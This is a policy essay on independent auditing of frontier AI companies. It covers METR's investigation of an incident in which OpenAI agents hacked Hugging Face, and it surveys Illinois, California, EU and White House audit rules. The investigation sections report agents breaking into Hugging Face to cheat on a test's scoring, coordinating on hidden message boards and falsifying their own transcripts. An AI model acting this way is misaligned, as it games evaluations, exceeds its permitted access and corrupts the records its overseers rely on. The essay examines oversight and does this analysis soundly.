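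On 15 October, three weeks before METR published this assessment, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team wider access, similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis. It can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

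This is an improvement because an assessor who can search the company's systems doesn't have to rely on files that somebody else selected. But matching the risk team's access may not be enough for an audit of governance. An auditor would also need board papers, whistleblowers' case files and the reasons for a dismissal, which a company's risk assessors wouldn't normally see.

### The investigation at OpenAI

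OpenAI set tighter terms for the investigation of the Hugging Face incident by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The three reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work that evening. The plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises, but the company invited them back twice, so they spent six days there in total. METR published the results on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

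OpenAI formally set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, though Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave it as 7 to 13 July. Virtually all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The formal period includes the alert of 27 June, after which OpenAI let a test continue, and the restart of 7 July. The investigators couldn't examine either decision because their questions were about the models and the test.

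The seven agreed questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The others resembled questions that METR had proposed in July for any investigation of this kind. METR had also proposed asking whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour, but the OpenAI investigation left these questions out. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs.

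The investigators could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that its researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems and had to request what they needed. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact, Tomek Korbak, about five weeks after the report came out.

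### Checking that the records were complete

Auditors can learn most from how the investigators discovered that their first set of records was inadequate. They had a copy of the message board the agents had used, and transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. OpenAI had selected the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six.

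The method works like a financial auditor's check for unrecorded sales. OpenAI had initially preferred to proceed with the existing data because collecting everything would take substantial extra time. It then repeated the method with about 300 messages, estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited the investigators back to examine a fuller set.

| Time at OpenAI | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
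|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Nothing confident, because they didn't know how complete the data was |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | The basic course of events, with most of the activity missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete account of the agents' activity on the main message board |

The investigators repeated the test with the final set on another 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. One failure in 100 implies, with 95% confidence, that the set included whoever wrote at least 95% of messages. Because some transcripts had gaps, METR estimated that it could see a little over 90% of activity.

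The investigators also had to consider whether the agents had tampered with the evidence, and found at least 96 transcripts with entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The cases they noticed were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out more skilful falsification. An auditor of human staff faces the same problem when employees can edit their own records, and should likewise look for a copy the employees couldn't access.

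### AI as the reader of evidence

The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. A transcript of two million tokens (words or parts of words) contains about 1.5 million words and would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work, and many of the transcripts were longer.

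METR reports several problems with the AI analysts. One missed a large amount of data in an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, so their summaries could make a deceptive act sound innocent. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to read all the results.

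GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents. METR didn't notice the model lying about the evidence, but doubted that it would have caught such lies. A financial auditor wouldn't let a suspect's colleague summarise the suspect's emails, and the objection to relying on GPT-5.6 Sol here is at least as strong.

Auditors of internal risk management will face a smaller version of the same problem if they use AI to search years of staff messages. They could test the AI by hiding some messages they have already read among the rest and counting how many it finds. If it finds 14 of 20 ignored safety warnings, it is probably missing a substantial share of the others too. Using a second model from a different developer would reduce the risk of shared bias but not remove it.

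The wording of the search also matters. METR's first search for deception didn't find the falsified entries. A later search specifically for tampering found the 96 transcripts but still missed several cases. An auditor who asks an AI to search only for "retaliation" might similarly miss a case where a manager stops inviting somebody to meetings.

### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics argue that METR should not have called this an independent investigation. OpenAI chose the dates and the initial data, and could have refused to invite the investigators back. It could also redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. OpenAI sent redactions and comments on drafts in four rounds between 2 and 24 August. In response, METR changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from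 the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let it publish only 30, so METR paraphrased others.

METR's investigators acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and note that OpenAI was forthcoming and shared more data when they asked.

The terms also fell short of what METR had recommended a month earlier. The Decoder reported that METR wanted outside investigators to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The investigators at OpenAI got interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts. But METR had also recommended quick, narrow investigations to establish basic facts, since a full one could take months. A six-day investigation by three people is defensible as such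 a first step if a fuller one follows.

The investigators discovered things the public would not have learned from OpenAI alone, which is the best reply to the critics. In July, OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the hacking test. The investigators found that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on it. The investigators also established that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, and explained how much evidence they might be missing. Their report is 91 pages long and mostly about the agents' behaviour, while OpenAI's 37-page report covers the whole incident. OpenAI's report also drew on the investigators' work, so comparing the two reports probably understates what the investigators contributed.

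The reply does not hold for the company's own conduct. Only OpenAI's report describes the sighting in May, the advice to continue in June, the restart on 7 July and the delay on 19 July. The investigators had not seen that report before publication (Greenblatt, 2026), and checking its claims was outside their scope. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's account and any findings by journalists to learn who knew what and who made the decisions.

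Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. If those researchers already knew this in early July, that is another sign that information was not reaching the leaders who handled the incident. But they may have learned it only during the later investigation. An investigator with a wider scope would have asked each researcher when they found out and whom they told.

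Despite the limits, the investigators found gaps in OpenAI's data and corrected its explanation of the attack, but they could not ask about its managers. Their work can fairly be called an independent analysis of the agents' behaviour, but not an independent investigation of the incident.

### What METR saw of registers, channels and stops

Cotra (2026) gives a reason why METR concentrates on estimating risks instead of checking compliance. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal essay, Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make structured claims about safety that anybody can cleanly verify. This is a strong objection to auditing a claim that a model will never resist human control, since nobody has a settled way to measure that. It is much weaker for a claim that staff pause suspicious activity within 30 minutes, which an auditor can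 check against the times in a log.

METR could add some of these checks with little extra work. When it interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, for example, it could have asked each of them who has the power to stop a training run and when somebody last used it. Conflicting answers would themselves have been worth reporting. METR now proposes to analyse developers' internal incidents in future assessments, which would give it information closer to what a risk register contains.

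For each exercise, the table shows the evidence METR has described that is relevant to risk registers, reporting channels or stop decisions. None of it is a risk register or a record of a decision to stop. A blank means METR has described nothing relevant.

| Exercise | Risk registers | Reporting channels | Stop decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Incidents that companies chose to report privately | | |
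| Investigation at OpenAI | | | OpenAI's statement that it had deactivated the main model |
| Assessment of Anthropic | The private version of the August risk report | | Estimates of research speed, which help determine whether a halt condition applies |

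## The Illinois audit law and related rules

METR could examine only what each company agreed to show it, but Illinois will soon require large developers to let an auditor see their records. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The bill had passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but companies don't have to publish a safety framework under it or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028.

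### Who needs an audit, and of what

The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Google DeepMind would qualify because Alphabet's revenue is included. A start-up with billions in investment but no revenue would not qualify, however capable its model. A company whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would begin 90 days later.

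Each year, the company must hire a third party to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the company to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, incident response, internal governance and the risks of using models internally. Because the company is legally required to follow its framework, the auditor has to check compliance with the company's own commitments as well as the statute's other requirements.

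Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Read literally, this requires the auditor to check public claims too, such as what OpenAI has said about how quickly it can halt its research models.

The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material". If staff paused a training run on time in 19 of 21 cases, one auditor might accept the two lapses, while another might report a material deviation because both involved the company's most dangerous model.

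The Act doesn't set a level of assurance. It requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which should rule out an audit based only on interviews, since the PCAOB never accepts interviews alone as enough. But an auditor who samples a few incident files and one who reads them all could both reasonably claim to have met the requirement.

The Act has no deadline for finishing an audit and doesn't specify the period an audit must cover. The framework and audit duties both start on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that day would have no record of compliance with the Illinois framework rules to examine. Evidence that a developer's controls work in practice takes months to accumulate, so the first informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

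### Access, independence and records

The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the Act. If they disagree about what is necessary, the Act provides no way to settle the dispute. The auditor's report must describe the information she reviewed and can mention a refusal, but the Act does not explicitly require her to list what the company withheld.

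The company may also make auditors work on its premises and restrict what they note down, copy or keep. These precautions protect secrets, but auditors normally keep working papers so that others can check how they reached their conclusions. An auditor who leaves without notes will struggle to defend a critical report if the company disputes it. The company could instead store the papers on its premises in a safe that only the auditor can open.

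The Act forbids a company from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The company may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, which lists everyone who worked on it and any conflicts of interest they have. For individual staff, the Act explicitly requires only this disclosure, so an audit firm might be able to assign somebody who owns shares in the developer, as long as the report mentions it. The AVERI paper would bar such a person from leading the audit. The company also chooses its own auditor, and the Act doesn't expressly stop that auditor from selling it consulting services.

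Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The company may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

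State officials can request the report, but the company may redact their copy on the same grounds. The official who enforces the law may therefore see less of the evidence than the auditor the company pays. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given the Attorney General the unredacted report on request, according to LegiPlex. Illinois's decision to allow redaction is hard to justify, because the Act already exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public records requests.

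The Act doesn't require companies to keep the logs and messages that an auditor would examine. If a company deletes staff messages after 90 days, an auditor who arrives in December will find none from the first eight months of the year.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which may reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Penalties can apply to a company that skips the audit, makes false statements, fails to report a critical safety incident or breaks its own framework. A bad audit result may give the Attorney General evidence of a violation, but it is not a violation in itself. Withholding files from the auditor isn't on the list of violations, though the Attorney General could argue that an audit without those files does not satisfy the Act.

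The maximum fine for skipping a first audit is about the same as the AVERI paper's lowest cost estimate for an AAL-2 audit. The fine alone therefore gives a company little reason to pay for a thorough audit. However, a company that openly refused an audit would also face larger fines later and bad publicity.

### The register, the channel and the stop under the Act

The Act doesn't mention risk registers or halt conditions. Section 20 requires an anonymous reporting channel, with the same monthly and quarterly updates as California's SB 53, but the audit covers only Section 10. What the auditor must examine therefore depends largely on what the company wrote in its framework.

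| | Must examine | May examine | Need not examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk register | Any register the framework promises | An unpromised register, as evidence of how the company assesses risks | Whether a register exists, if the framework doesn't promise one |
| Reporting channel | Any channel the framework relies on | The channel as one of the company's internal controls | Whether the channel meets the requirements of Section 20 |
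| Stop procedure | Any halt condition in the framework, and the promised response to critical incidents | Drills and records of past stops, as evidence of how controls work | A halt condition that appears only in a separate voluntary policy |

The auditor has the strongest case for seeing a risk register when she examines internal use, because the company must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, by default every three months. She can compare each summary with the register. If the register lists a severe risk from an internal coding agent and the summary omits it, she needs to know who left it out.

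The required assessment of internal controls also covers the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who put the framework into practice. A careful auditor would read this as a duty to examine what those people have the authority to decide. For the invented register entry on stolen weights, that would mean checking whether the head of security can actually refuse an export, though a less careful auditor might accept an organisation chart.

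Surprisingly, the Act doesn't require the audit to cover the reporting channel. An auditor can still include it under internal controls, and a good one would, since managers can't manage risks that employees are afraid to report. But the auditor has no duty to check whether the company sent any of its monthly updates.

Employees who talk to an auditor may have better protection in Illinois than in California. Section 20, much like SB 53, lists who may receive a protected report and doesn't mention auditors. But the Act amends the state's general Whistleblower Act, which will forbid retaliation against any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith, and doesn't limit who can receive the disclosure. A court might read that protection narrowly, so a written promise from the company not to retaliate would still be useful.

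A company can limit how much of its stop procedure the auditor must check by putting its halt condition only in a voluntary policy, not in the framework that the law covers. A useful audit report would list any promise to halt that appears only in the voluntary policy.

OpenAI's handling of the early warnings before the Hugging Face incident shows what the audit could add. If the law's framework and audit rules had applied in 2026, an auditor would have had to check whether OpenAI followed the incident response plan in its Frontier Governance Framework. In doing so, she should have found the messages from May and the ticket of 27 June. She might well have found them months after the break-in, because an annual audit isn't designed to catch problems in time to stop them. The audit would still have been useful for establishing who knew what, which OpenAI has not made public.

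### Publishing, following and checking

A legal duty to publish a framework is easy to enforce because anybody can check the company's website, but a duty to follow the framework is harder because breaches happen inside the company. For example, if a developer promises that a committee will review safeguards before staff use a new model internally, outsiders can't tell from the published framework whether the committee ever meets. If the law also requires compliance to be checked every year, somebody will ask for the committee's minutes even if nobody has complained.

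California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose the first two duties, but neither contains anything like the Illinois audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as otherwise very similar and notes that all of them require companies to publish, implement and comply with a framework.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Publish a framework | Follow it | Regular outside check |
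|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; these duties begin in 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and will have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. OpenAI's missed warnings support this objection. The public learned of them only because the company published its own timeline and two employees spoke to reporters.

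### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

California has started by regulating auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for choosing them, covering technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under review. It must also develop procedures for suspending those that misrepresent their work or keep poor records. Under the law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit.

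The second law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that nobody may offer or carry out an AI audit in California without registering. According to the bill summary on CalMatters, auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company they are auditing, and audit firms may not punish staff for whistleblowing. The whistleblowing rule would protect a junior auditor who thinks her boss is softening a report to keep a client. The Illinois Act has no equivalent of either rule.

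Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider a bill in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on the Illinois and California bills, so its forecast may be optimistic.

California may soon require audits too, although its recommendations are not yet law. On 18 November, the state recommended mandatory independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Companies would also need verified procedures for shutting down their models, so every auditor would have to examine those procedures. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 1047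 would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more explicit than the state laws about a company's internal organisation. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, monitoring them and assuring the board that the company manages them adequately. The code gives a head of internal audit as one example of who might provide that assurance, supported by an internal audit team or its equivalent and, where appropriate, outsiders. That is close to Schuett's proposal, though a company could argue that a much weaker arrangement is "equivalent".

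Companies that follow the code must record how they assess and reduce each model's risks, and the EU's AI Office can request those records. An auditor could use them to trace a risk from its first assessment to a release decision. But records organised by model may not work as a risk register. If five models share the same weakness in the system that stores their weights, the company also needs one entry for that weakness, with one owner responsible for fixing it.

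### What regulators would need

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California could put SB 53 into practice. Its title comes from the approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which companies design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, and government bodies verify their claims. The Carnegie report says that whether this works will depend on choices such as which companies the rules cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials sort information about incidents. It also urges California to strengthen its capacity for evaluating AI and to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

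Detailed frameworks matter because neither officials nor auditors can check compliance with a vague promise. Officials can then compare incident reports with the framework and the auditor's findings.

The Illinois definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow to help much with early warnings. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe that has already happened. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI might not have had to report the sightings in May and June 2026, even if its leaders had known about them. Officials would have to rely on the auditor to learn how a company handles such warnings.

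Officials also need staff who can tell a weak audit report from a strong one, and the companies they supervise compete to hire the same people. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has moved to Anthropic and another to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

### Objections to mandatory audits

Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported from California that lawmakers who want mandatory audits are still learning about the pitfalls. A common worry is that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, and for that reason American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. But this worry is a stronger argument against prescribing safeguards than against audits like the one in Illinois, where the auditor checks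 promises that the company wrote and can update. The drawback of that flexibility is that a company with a weak framework can pass.

The Illinois audit duty may also come too early, because auditors lack agreed standards. The Transparency Coalition writes that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risks is a voluntary one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body. California's criteria for verification organisations are due on the day the Illinois duty begins, so the first Illinois auditors will probably start work before anyone has tried those criteria. The Carnegie report says that acting early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks.

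A limited audit seems reasonable given that uncertainty, because checking compliance doesn't require a settled science of AI safety. Illinois has also allowed almost 18 months between the law's signing and the first audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If so, some auditors may get practice before Illinois requires audits.

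Companies could also face overlapping audits in several states. Illinois partly addresses this by letting a company comply with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, provided that the federal document also requires independent audits. Voluntary commitments to the White House would therefore not obviously qualify. The federal audit would have to cover incident reporting, even though the Illinois audit leaves out the state's own incident-reporting section. In California, SB 813 requires the agency to accept audit reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable.

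The Illinois law is weakest against the objection that audits will make companies promise less. SB 53 already gives companies a reason to avoid strict halt conditions, and a yearly audit strengthens that reason because someone is more likely to notice a breach. Illinois requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework. This may embarrass a company that deletes a promise, but it has no effect on companies that never made one. California's November recommendations would address the problem more directly by having the state set minimum standards for every AI company. Until a state does that, an Illinois auditor can only recommend that a company with a vague framework write a better one.

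## The White House accord and the independence of auditors

Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, a year before the Illinois audit duty begins. Their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after meeting President Donald Trump. The signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, who are Sundar Pichai, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang respectively, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk of xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which also publish safety frameworks, did not sign. In the accord, "super intelligence" means AI, and Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term on the same day.

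The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Its text, which has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", commits each company to four layers of controls and audits, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. They also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
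2. An internal team ensures that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the auditors and the teams that run the controls, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

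This is close to the three lines model, with an outside auditor added. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already followed several of these practices.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law, and that they would keep them either way.

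### The December deadlines

The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The first two columns of the table follow the White House statement, as reported in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

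| Deadline | Commitment | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether an existing safety team counts, even if it reports to the managers it checks |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must start, finish or report |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be working |
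| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who judges whether the minimum is high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of directors meet and check compliance | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

An audit firm hired on 31 December may have to wait a month for the standards it is supposed to check. The board committee could meet on the day those standards are due, before there is any record of whether staff follow them. An auditor needs several months of records to judge operating effectiveness, so a serious report before the summer of 2027 seems unlikely.

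It is also unclear how firm the dates are. Stan's table describes only the board meeting as an aim, but Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the companies "will aim" to meet all the commitments and that missing a deadline carries no clear penalty. For now, a company that misses one mainly risks embarrassment. In October the task force had told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

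The accord names no auditors (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026). As far as is publicly known, none of the six companies had named one by 6 December. Anthropic might present the METR team already working inside the company as its choice, because the accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor. But METR has mostly estimated risks, which is a different job from checking whether a company's controls work.

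### What the accord leaves open

The external auditor must assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The company decides what is intended, so the auditor is asked to assess operating effectiveness but not design effectiveness, and could truthfully approve a weak control that staff carry out faithfully.

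The four commitments set no audit criteria, such as how many records to examine or how many failures to accept. They don't entitle the auditor to any particular documents or interviews, or require anyone to publish the results. A company could keep its promise by hiring a firm for a two-week review of one output filter and showing the report only to its directors. That would be less than the minimalist compliance review that Homewood and colleagues describe, in which the company at least announces that a review took place.

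The commitments also do not mention reporting channels or stop procedures. An auditor could argue that a stop procedure is a control against unintended access and that a reporting channel is a form of detection, but the company could disagree.

OpenAI's detection system raised an alert on 27 June, but the test continued. An auditor working to the accord's wording could report that detection had operated as intended without asking why nobody stopped the test. Making sure that problems get fixed is a task for the internal team and the board committee, and the accord does not include it in the external auditor's assignment. An auditor who wants to examine decisions about stopping should therefore make sure the contract covers this work before signing.

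### When the company chooses and pays

An auditor is independent if the company can't influence her findings through anything it gives her or takes away. The accord calls for an "independent" auditor but leaves each company to find its own auditor, agree on the scope and, presumably, pay for the audit.

Letting a developer choose its auditor can distort the result even if every firm is honest, because firms may differ in skill or in what they consider serious. Suppose a developer's stop procedure has a serious flaw, and any given audit firm has a 70% chance of finding and reporting it. If somebody else assigns the firm, the developer has a 30% chance of a clean report. If the developer can sound out three firms first, and the firms reach their conclusions independently, the chance that at least one would give it a clean report is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and the developer only has to guess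 which one.

Being paid by the developer also gives an auditor a reason to be lenient. A firm that earns $1 million a year from an audit, and could expect to keep the client for ten years, risks up to $10 million by writing a harsh report. It loses no money by writing a lenient one unless something goes wrong and somebody traces the failure to the audit. Because the accord has only six signatories, a firm that specialises in these audits would struggle to replace a lost client.

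Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' security and AI controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour, and an audit firm might assess controls it had helped to design.

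The article discloses that Schellman sells such assessments, so stricter rules on who qualifies would probably bring it business and shut out some competitors. Desai's remedies therefore call for some caution, but the criticism is correct because the accord lacks the definitions. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, transparent methods, independent review of the auditors' own work, and reports that state what the auditors left out. These rules would make a weak audit easier to recognise, but the company being audited could still choose and pay its auditor.

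### Licences and a standards board

If audit firms needed a licence, and a government could withdraw it from a firm that signed misleading reports, the firm would have to weigh one client's fee against its whole business. California's new register of auditors is a step towards licensing. Licensing would also reduce the number of auditors, at least at first. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. If a licensing body required this, very few firms would qualify, and those few could charge a lot.

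The licensing body would also need rules to enforce, and nobody has agreed on any for frontier AI. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent board to write and update them. It distinguishes standards for AI, which specify what systems or their makers must do, from audit standards, which specify how auditors must check. A fixed document would soon be out of date. For example, ChatGPT moved to a new model and gained the ability to interpret and generate images in less than a year, so an audit standard written for the original version would have been inadequate by the end of 2023.

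Manheim and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's development process and safety culture as well as its finished models. They point out that assessors in US aviation ask employees how they perceive the safety culture, and that crewed spaceflight programmes gave lower-level decision-makers more veto power. An AI audit standard based on these examples would cover much of what the accord omits, by requiring auditors to ask staff whether they feel able to report a danger and to check whether a duty manager can stop a run in practice.

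The accord leaves this work to the companies, which agreed to meet regularly and write safety standards and best practices together. Faisal reports that their contact with the task force will now run through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Manheim and colleagues argue that industry-led standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts. Companies should advise the board, since they know their systems best and a board that ignored them might write rules nobody could apply. But they should not control it, because they have an obvious interest in standards they already meet.

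Private standards are also appearing. AIUC, a start-up, has released a framework for AI audits and, according to Desai, now offers certification with the AICPA, the US accountants' association. The service combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents. Auditors repeat the technical tests every quarter, which suits a technology that changes this fast.

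A standards board would let outsiders say that an audit fell short of an agreed minimum, which nobody can do today. It would need money, time and experts from the same small pool as the auditors. Companies could also capture it, a danger that Manheim and colleagues recognise from the regulation of medicines. It would not by itself remove the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own auditors. US financial auditors follow the PCAOB's standards, but the companies they audit still pay them.

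### Changing who pays and who stays

Outside funding addresses that conflict directly. A public body could charge every developer a fee, assign the auditors and pay them, so that no company could reward a lenient firm. The fee would be negligible for companies of this size. The politics would be harder, because a compulsory fee needs a law, and the officials who assign auditors would have to resist pressure from the companies and from politicians who want a particular company to look good or bad. Outside funding doesn't make an auditor fully independent if the company still controls access. METR takes no fees from developers, but its need for good relations with them has affected what it published.

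An easier way to make auditors more independent would require no new law. Each signatory has promised to have an independent board committee, and that committee could choose the auditor, set the fee and decide whether to renew the contract. Directors may also prefer a clean report, but they are further from the work than the managers whose decisions the auditor examines. The companies could make this change before the committees' first meetings in January.

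Rotation addresses the risk that auditors grow too close to the people they audit. In an essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo said that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks on Fridays find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. But he thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. This is especially true for reporting channels, because staff rarely tell a stranger what they are afraid to report.

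Replacing the auditors every few years would limit such friendships, and a new team would have a reason to recheck the old team's conclusions. But each new team would have to learn how the company works. If that takes four months and the company changes teams every two years, its auditors would still be learning for a sixth of the time. Changing the individuals but keeping the same audit firm would preserve some knowledge, though the firm would still want to keep the client.

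If people harmed by a model could sue an auditor who had negligently approved its safeguards, leniency would become a financial risk for auditors. But auditors would also charge more, narrow the scope of their audits and hedge their conclusions, and none could pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Liability would therefore work best for moderate harms that a court can trace to a particular failure.

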